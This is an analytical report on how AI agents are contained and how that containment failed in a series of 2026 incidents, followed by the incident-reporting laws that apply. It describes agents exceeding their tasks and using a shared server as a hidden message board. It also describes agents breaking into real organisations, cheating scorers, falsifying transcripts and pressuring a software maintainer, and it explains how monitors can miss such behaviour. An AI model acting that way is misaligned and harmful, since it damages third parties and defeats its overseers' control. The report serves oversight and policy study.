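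Most engine developers released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, and gVisor's developers usually released one months before the announcement. But arrakis, despite its stronger type of isolation, used an old engine that lacked fixes for two serious flaws. It would still meet an isolation standard that required only "a virtual machine". Daytona was up to date, but operators could not add five of seven extra protections without changing its source code.

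Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not rank microsandbox's engine on its lack of known flaws. They found no public fuzzing or academic study of it, so it may be that few people have looked. Restricting an engine's requests to the host's kernel does not guarantee safety either. The engine behind e2b can make only 55 kinds of request, the lowest limit they recorded, but both of its published flaws could let code affect the host.

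The comparison covers one operator running untrusted code on its own machines. It excludes attacks on the software that creates and manages sandboxes, separation between customers, leaks through shared processors, and unpublished flaws. A comparison of engines also cannot show whether someone left a password in the sandbox or allowed a web address that should have been blocked. At Anthropic, the standard hypervisors and gVisor held up, while the company's own allowlist filter failed. Anthropic's engineers conclude that the weakest layer is the one a company builds itself, because outsiders have spent far less time attacking it.

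AISI tested isolation more directly in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026) by putting agents in 18 deliberately flawed containers, each inside a hardened virtual machine, and telling them to break out. Advanced models often escaped when the flaw was a common configuration mistake. The largest models also solved some intermediate scenarios, but none solved the hardest, which AISI estimates would take an experienced professional one or two hours. All the successful escapes used publicly known weaknesses, so long delays in updating a sandbox are a serious problem. Because AISI planted the flaws, its results show how well agents exploit an existing weakness, not how often they would escape from a well-maintained sandbox.

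### How many clean runs are enough

To estimate that rate, an evaluator could run an agent many times and count the breaches. If there are none in *n* independent runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is why a limit of one in a million needs three million clean sessions to support it. If each run has a probability *p* of a breach, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

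If an evaluator runs 100 tests without a breach, they can be 95% confident only that the breach rate is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs without a breach. A large developer could do that in a month with 1,000 agents that each complete one run a day. But even a sandbox with a true breach rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, would have about a 26% chance of at least one breach during the test. After one breach, the evaluator would need about 47,000 runs in total to support the same limit. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company that makes a million runs a year should expect about 100 breaches a year.

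Testing two layers of protection separately can support a low combined failure rate with few runs, but only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that a sandbox and a monitor each fail 1% of the time, which about 300 clean runs of each would be enough to support. If their failures are independent, multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000 after only 600 runs. Otherwise, the sandbox's failure rate has to be multiplied by the rate at which the monitor fails *when the sandbox has already failed*. If the monitor misses half of the breaches that get through the sandbox, the combined rate is 1 in 200, which is 50 times worse. This could happen if both layers depend on the same password or settings file, or if an agent good enough to beat one is usually good enough to beat the other.

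Even if the layers are fully independent, a breach rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about three breaches in 30,000 runs, with only a 5% chance of none. A developer that wants to demonstrate a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs layers that each fail less than 1% of the time.

Agents break the assumptions behind these calculations in several ways. An agent that searches for weaknesses can make many attempts in one run and learn from each. The nearest figures from Anthropic concern prompt injection, in which outsiders plant instructions for an agent to follow. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt. The single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. If attempts were independent, a 0.1% success rate would give an attacker about a 9.5% chance of succeeding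 at least once in 100 attempts. The observed rate may be lower partly because of rounding, and perhaps also because some targets resisted however often the attackers tried.

An average can also hide a particular weakness. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude leaked credentials in 24 of 25 retries. The benchmark for planted instructions did not cover this case, because the prompt came from a trusted user. A sandbox can likewise pass thousands of ordinary tests and fail almost every time in a situation they left out.

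When agents share messages or memory, every later run may use a weakness that one of them has found and recorded, so breaches arrive in clusters. Anthropic similarly warns that if an outsider's malicious instructions enter an agent's lasting memory, they load again each time the agent starts.

The breach rate also varies between versions of a model and with the computing budget given to a single version. AISI found that larger models escaped more often and that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing budget. It stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A sandbox that holds at that budget might fail if a developer lets the same model work for much longer. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Anthropic has seen Claude identify the benchmark it was working on. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises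 a test could produce 30,000 clean runs and then breach the sandbox in normal use. Although one breach is enough to show that a sandbox can fail, clean runs are therefore evidence only about the specific model, sandbox, budget and kind of task tested.

### Anthropic's argument for limiting the damage

In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers argued that developers should limit the harm a failure could do. Better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but the possible damage kept growing as models became more capable and gained more access. The engineers therefore put barriers around the agent first and treated the model's training and filters as a second layer. For example, the filter that approves actions in Claude Code's "auto mode" stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so a sandbox still has to limit the effects of the rest.

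Anthropic matches the isolation in its products to the user's ability to supervise. Programmers can usually understand the commands Claude Code proposes, so process limits and occasional approvals may be enough. Office workers often can't, so Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with a fixed boundary. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and Claude can reach only the folders the user shared. Administrators can make a folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions. Claude could still ruin files in a folder it can edit, but the user decides how much to put there.

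This approach has an advantage over testing alone because nobody has to predict why an agent will fail. In the February exercise, Claude's own defences had little to detect, since the request appeared to come from its user. Limits on network and file access would have stopped the leak whatever its cause.

But the barriers also have to cover everything the agent can do. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project, so the trust prompt Anthropic had relied on came too late. Limiting damage is harder still inside an AI company, where agents are useful largely because they have broad access. Anthropic's rule for its products also depends on who is supervising the agent, and it does not specify a stronger sandbox for a more capable model, even though a model that can find new flaws in operating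 systems could attack the software that forms the barrier.

### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

By early 2026, Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, which in testing found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in its *System Card* (2026) that it would not release the model generally, largely because of these abilities. It gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. AISI also tested the model and found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

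Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and held the model back because attackers could use the same skills as defenders. Its best-known refusal to release a model therefore came from a separate judgement about benefits and harms, and no capability threshold would oblige it to do the same next time.

Early signs of the model's ability worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, the first time it had done so. The review was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic reported heavy use for coding, generating data and other agent work. A passage quoted in the online post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* adds that staff often gave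 the model more access and less supervision than its predecessors because it was so reliable.

Several of Anthropic's findings about Mythos Preview are reasons for caution about a one-day review. Anthropic called it its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure, but rated the risk from misalignment "very low" and still higher than for earlier models. On rare occasions the model took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it sometimes seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic also found late in its evaluation that it had been at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and overestimating how reliably it could monitor the model's reasoning.

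Anthropic expected to release equally capable models once defenders had strengthened important systems and safeguards had improved. According to mythos.one, Claude Fable 5 became generally available about two months later, on 9 June, with a safeguard that sends high-risk requests to an older model.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during February and March 2026. It published the results that May in its first Frontier Risk Report, a pilot. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how their staff used agents. METR could therefore assess each company's models together with its monitoring, which a comparison of sandbox engines leaves out.

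METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. That second conclusion is reassuring only if someone suspects a problem and investigates, so it does not cover a small rogue deployment that nobody noticed.

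Part of the evidence came from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a growing catalogue of 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 incidents the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

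These figures cannot give a failure rate, because METR did not count the runs in which nothing went wrong. It also selected the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's, which probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its agents behave. The finding about logs has a similar weakness, because an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents.

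METR also tested monitoring by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and planning would have caught this almost immediately. METR thought the models of the time would struggle to evade monitors as the researcher did, because they had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. That protection depends on companies recording and checking the reasoning, and it would weaken if models learned to plan without writing anything down.

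The report's judgement applied to early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In late July, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unauthorised action against real organisations (Willison, *Incident Report*, 2026).

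## The containment failures of May to October 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since late May. They had investigated twice, and each time had let the tests continue or restart. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and AISI reported that agents in their own hacking tests had also acted against real organisations.

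### What OpenAI's staff knew before July

OpenAI blocked or restricted internet access in its training and test sandboxes. It ran an internal package server so that agents could still install software, and this server could fetch packages from outside. OpenAI gave many agents the same password for the server, which therefore connected sandboxes that were meant to be separate.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent first wrote a file to the server on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not open, a task OpenAI had set by mistake. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. Four days later, an agent in another run left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The agents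 did not need to exploit a software flaw, because the shared password already let them write to the server.

By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. That day, OpenAI agents in a separate research workload created a repository on Hugging Face without permission, using account credentials they had found exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the intrusion at Hugging Face that followed more than six weeks later.

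Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The team had detected at least part of the problem, but escalation failed, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn what these observations meant.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain why. Perhaps the staff saw attacks as normal in a hacking test, which would make a real breach easy to dismiss.

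The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic made the server unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident and found that agents had controlled the server as administrators. It took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days, it also removed the shared password from new workloads and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. It reported the flaw to the server's developer.

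These were sensible repairs to a compromised server, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not yet understood the wider implications for containment. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Rebuilding the server erased the board only as a side effect.

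Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, but the agents still had access to a package server, they were still being given tasks they could not solve, and there was still no monitor reading their reasoning. They reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

### The intrusion and its discovery

On 9 July, agents got past OpenAI's outbound network controls and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. The next day, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took production credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level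 access across several clusters.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems and announced the breach on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving package-server credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and notified Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and shut down the last known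 version of the responsible model family on 29 July.

The detection lag depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the intrusion began, and OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion a day later. The alert came 54 days after the first forbidden internet access on 26 May, although some staff had seen the problem almost at once. A rule on detection lag therefore has to specify which event the lag is measured from and whose knowledge counts as detection.

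OpenAI's first account, published on 21 July, omitted the late-May observation, the decision of 27 June and the security incident of 5 July, which appeared only in the August report. In the July account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", credited its own security team with discovering the activity and labelled the findings preliminary. Anyone relying on that account would have concluded that the main problem was an unknown software flaw.

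### How many agents took part

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board.

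Agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model with its usual safeguards reduced, played a smaller part. One agent coordinated much of the work on the board and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway, while others refused.

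Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found those answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

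This evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But OpenAI says the falsification attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors received.

Their investigation also mainly covered 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the affair, and they did not verify OpenAI's report. Outsiders have therefore examined how the agents behaved, but only OpenAI has given an account of what its staff knew and decided in May, June and early July.

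### The safeguards missing from the test

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without several protections that it uses in its products. It switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also ran without the product's runtime and without its system prompt, which tells a model to stay within its task. No second model reviewed risky actions before the agents took them.

These tests also ran without monitors that read the model's written reasoning, although OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

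OpenAI had a good reason to leave out the classifiers, which would have blocked the hacking that the test was meant to measure. A cautious system prompt might also lower a model's score. But a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff does not make the agent less capable, so the purpose of the test did not justify leaving it out.

OpenAI later estimated how much the missing safeguards would have helped. ChatGPT's production runtime and system prompt could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. In preliminary experiments, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI also estimates that the reasoning monitors it had in place by late August would have caught the initial activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging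 Face.

That last estimate is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But after the incident OpenAI expanded its monitoring and used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so this incident is an easier test for them than the next one. The estimate also concerns only the alert. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and a largely correct explanation of it, but the run continued. An extra day would have prevented the breach only if someone had used it to stop the agents.

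### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for agents that had reached the internet. It began on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs reviewed.

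All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed until the review.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, and broke into a real one with a matching web address. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

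Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry's security checks removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to reach further systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

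The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found them. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier review had missed. The transcripts showed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real third parties after it was unable to abort its task. The incident had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* (2026).

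Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was simulated. In its later assessment of all four incidents, Anthropic (2026) concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that its surroundings were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish its task.

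The experiments support this revision, at least for Mythos 5. When researchers replayed parts of its run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

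That improvement may not extend to other developers. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Its work on containing internal agents had left out evaluations, especially those run with outside companies.

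Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents. Those that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but a separate set that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning was misleading. This is another reason for caution about OpenAI's estimate. Monitors that read reasoning work well when agents describe their misconduct plainly, as many of OpenAI's did, but less well when an agent has wrongly concluded that nothing is real.

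On 10 October, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* Anthropic's disclosure that its agents had also interfered with government websites during testing.

### AISI's test with internet access

AISI's incident happened between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's disclosure and while Anthropic's hacking tests were suspended. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them, in 122 runs altogether. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers.

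In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

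On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. That was much faster than OpenAI's response, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. According to Anthropic's August post, AISI published its report on 4 August.

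The sandbox worked, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's systems. The problem was that AISI allowed open internet access, which it had judged acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough. The prompts did not forbid agents to use the internet against real people, and some wrongly led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its intended scope. The prompts can't fully explain the behavior, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

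There had been recent warnings. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, AISI published its finding that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. By 24 July, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. Its July post says it notified Irregular and the affected organisations three days later, but doesn't mention notifying any other evaluators. If Anthropic had sent a warning on 24 July to everyone testing the model, AISI would have had a reason to cut the connection before its agents began to misbehave.

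### Defeated barriers, open connections and granted access

The table compares the cases, with separate rows for OpenAI's earlier failures because staff noticed them before the intrusion.

| Case | Purpose of the run | Control relied on | Who noticed | Detection lag | Third parties affected | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Training | Restricted internet access and an internal package server | An internal team | About two weeks from the first message, but incident leaders were not aware | Hugging Face and users whose credentials were exposed | OpenAI, 26 August |
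| OpenAI, 26 June to 5 July | Hacking test | The same | OpenAI's security tool, then staff investigating an outage | One day, but the run continued | None reported | OpenAI, 26 August |
| OpenAI, July | Hacking test | The same, after repairs | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security tool | Eight days from the start of the intrusion to OpenAI's alert | Hugging Face and accounts on four other services | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
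| Anthropic, three cases from April onwards | Hacking tests | A partner's environment, believed to be offline | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts | Up to about three months | Three organisations, and 14 other systems that ran harmful code | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic, January | Hacking test | The same | Anthropic, collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months | Third parties, not named | Anthropic, 9 September |
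| AISI, July | Hacking test | A virtual machine, with internet access allowed | AISI's general security monitoring | Up to three days | GitHub, software maintainers and others the agents contacted | AISI, 4 August |

Only OpenAI's agents got past a working barrier. They found previously unknown flaws in the package server, including another in July after OpenAI had repaired the first. Stronger isolation might have stopped them, particularly if OpenAI had kept them from reaching a service with internet access. Ordinary configuration was also partly to blame, because the agents needed only the shared password to create the first message board.

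At Anthropic, no barrier separated the agents from the internet, so a stronger virtual machine would have made no difference. Someone needed to check before each test that the connection was closed. At AISI, the sandbox worked and the connection was open on purpose, so the remedy was to limit what agents could do online.

An isolation standard that specified only sandbox strength would have addressed one of the three organisations' failures. A standard that required checks on network settings only above a high capability threshold would also fall short, because less capable models could still cause this kind of harm. OpenAI's intrusion required exceptional hacking ability, but Anthropic's agents in the three July cases used basic techniques, and the oldest incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Checks on network settings are cheap enough to apply to any agent that can attack other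 computers, while the most expensive barriers can be reserved for more capable models.

No operator reported that a monitor designed to watch the test caught the incident as it happened. General security tools caught some of the activity at OpenAI and AISI, and Anthropic found its cases by searching old records. Hacking tests need dedicated monitoring because their normal traffic looks hostile, and a general tool cannot easily tell a permitted target from a real system.

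### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

The incident rates published by Anthropic and AISI are not directly comparable. Anthropic's first review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and AISI found them in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. All of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude *could* have obtained it, and many of those agents may never have had an open connection. Anthropic's count also left out the transcripts that its first search had missed.

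AISI's average combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. At OpenAI, the message board linked hundreds of runs in the same way. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents is better understood as one large failure than as 700 separate ones.

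Nobody can calculate an industry-wide rate of containment failures, because the number of uneventful runs is mostly unknown. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched in July, and no other company has published a comparable review. Nearly all the cases also come from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so they are good evidence about that kind of test but little evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent exceeds its limits.

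The number of undetected failures is even harder to estimate. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had disclosed its own failure, and OpenAI made the connection partly because Hugging Face had published first. If Hugging Face had not published, the Anthropic cases might still be unknown. A company may therefore have no disclosed failures because its isolation is good or because it has never searched its transcripts.

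Anthropic's second, much wider search scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is the best evidence any developer has published about its own undetected failures, but four cases are a weak test of a search. A search with only a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four in advance, so they could have been easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of failure.

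Less serious events are even more likely to go unreported. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. It mentioned them in one sentence, without saying how many there were. OpenAI's failures in May and June would have looked similar at the time and became public only because of what happened in July.

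## Incident reporting laws and how they met the 2026 failures

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under the law. Jonathan Snow of that office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Everything the public knew about the hack by then came from voluntary disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI.

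### What the laws require

A reporting law needs a trigger, which defines what a company must report, and a clock, which sets how long the company has and when that time starts. The text of SB 53 is in *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a public database of AI laws. Two similar laws take effect on 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports. OpenAI has signed the code, which is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's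 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Law | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", with four alternative definitions | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential; anonymised annual summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
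| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Confidential; anonymised annual summary from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, Article 55 and code | A "serious incident" | Under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No duty to publish reports | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

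All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every developer of such a model has to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the fine alone gives it little reason to report.

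The state reports can also be very short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. The EU code requires the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and a root cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed. Under the code, developers can send some of this later, but they must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

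### The July hack under California's definition

SB 53 counts any of the following as a critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

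The clauses on weights and loss of control don't apply, because both require an injury and the hack injured nobody. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in any ordinary sense, so the loss-of-control clause would apply if it didn't require an injury.

The clause on catastrophic harm does not apply because its thresholds are too high. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things. OpenAI's agents did two of them, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. Stolen code and data might count as damage, since the law includes intangible property, but no published account puts the losses anywhere near $1 billion.

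The remaining category, deception, is much harder to decide. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, reported that developers must report only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text doesn't support the first claim, because the deception clause requires only an increase in risk, not death, injury or damage.

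The second claim is too broad. The exclusion appears only in the deception clause, so if an agent escaped during a test and injured someone, the developer would still have to report it. It also covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to get around its controls, and OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure hacking skill. KQED mentions a test that fits the exclusion better, in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model to escape its sandbox and send a message back. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the safety filters off invites agents to attack whatever is in their way, but OpenAI never asked the agents to deceive it.

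On a plain reading, the exclusion probably does not cover ExploitGym, and whether the deception clause applies depends on what the agents did. Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts, though OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect its monitors' logs. That may not matter, since the clause covers what a model does "to subvert" monitoring, whether or not it succeeds. It is less clear whether falsifying a record to fool an automatic scorer would count as subverting monitoring. Lawyers could disagree most about the last requirement, which is showing that the deception increased the risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

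The state's conclusion is therefore defensible but far from obvious. An agency spokesperson correctly told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, but that doesn't address the deception clause.

SB 53 could still apply in another way, because it lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability. Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can sue under the law, has announced an investigation into the hack. Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, since the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* is open to the public, but the agency has to review only reports from developers.

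Anthropic's July cases fall more clearly outside the definition. They injured nobody, and a model that mistakes real targets for simulated ones is not deceiving its developer. Neither AISI nor Irregular, which built Anthropic's test environments, had a duty to report, because the law places that duty on the company that trained the model.

### The trigger New York gave up

New York and Illinois copied California's four clauses almost word for word, so the July hack would have raised the same questions there, but with a shorter reporting deadline. New York's legislature had originally passed a broader version. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a duty to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The National Law Review also lists critical failures of technical or administrative controls among the reportable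 events.

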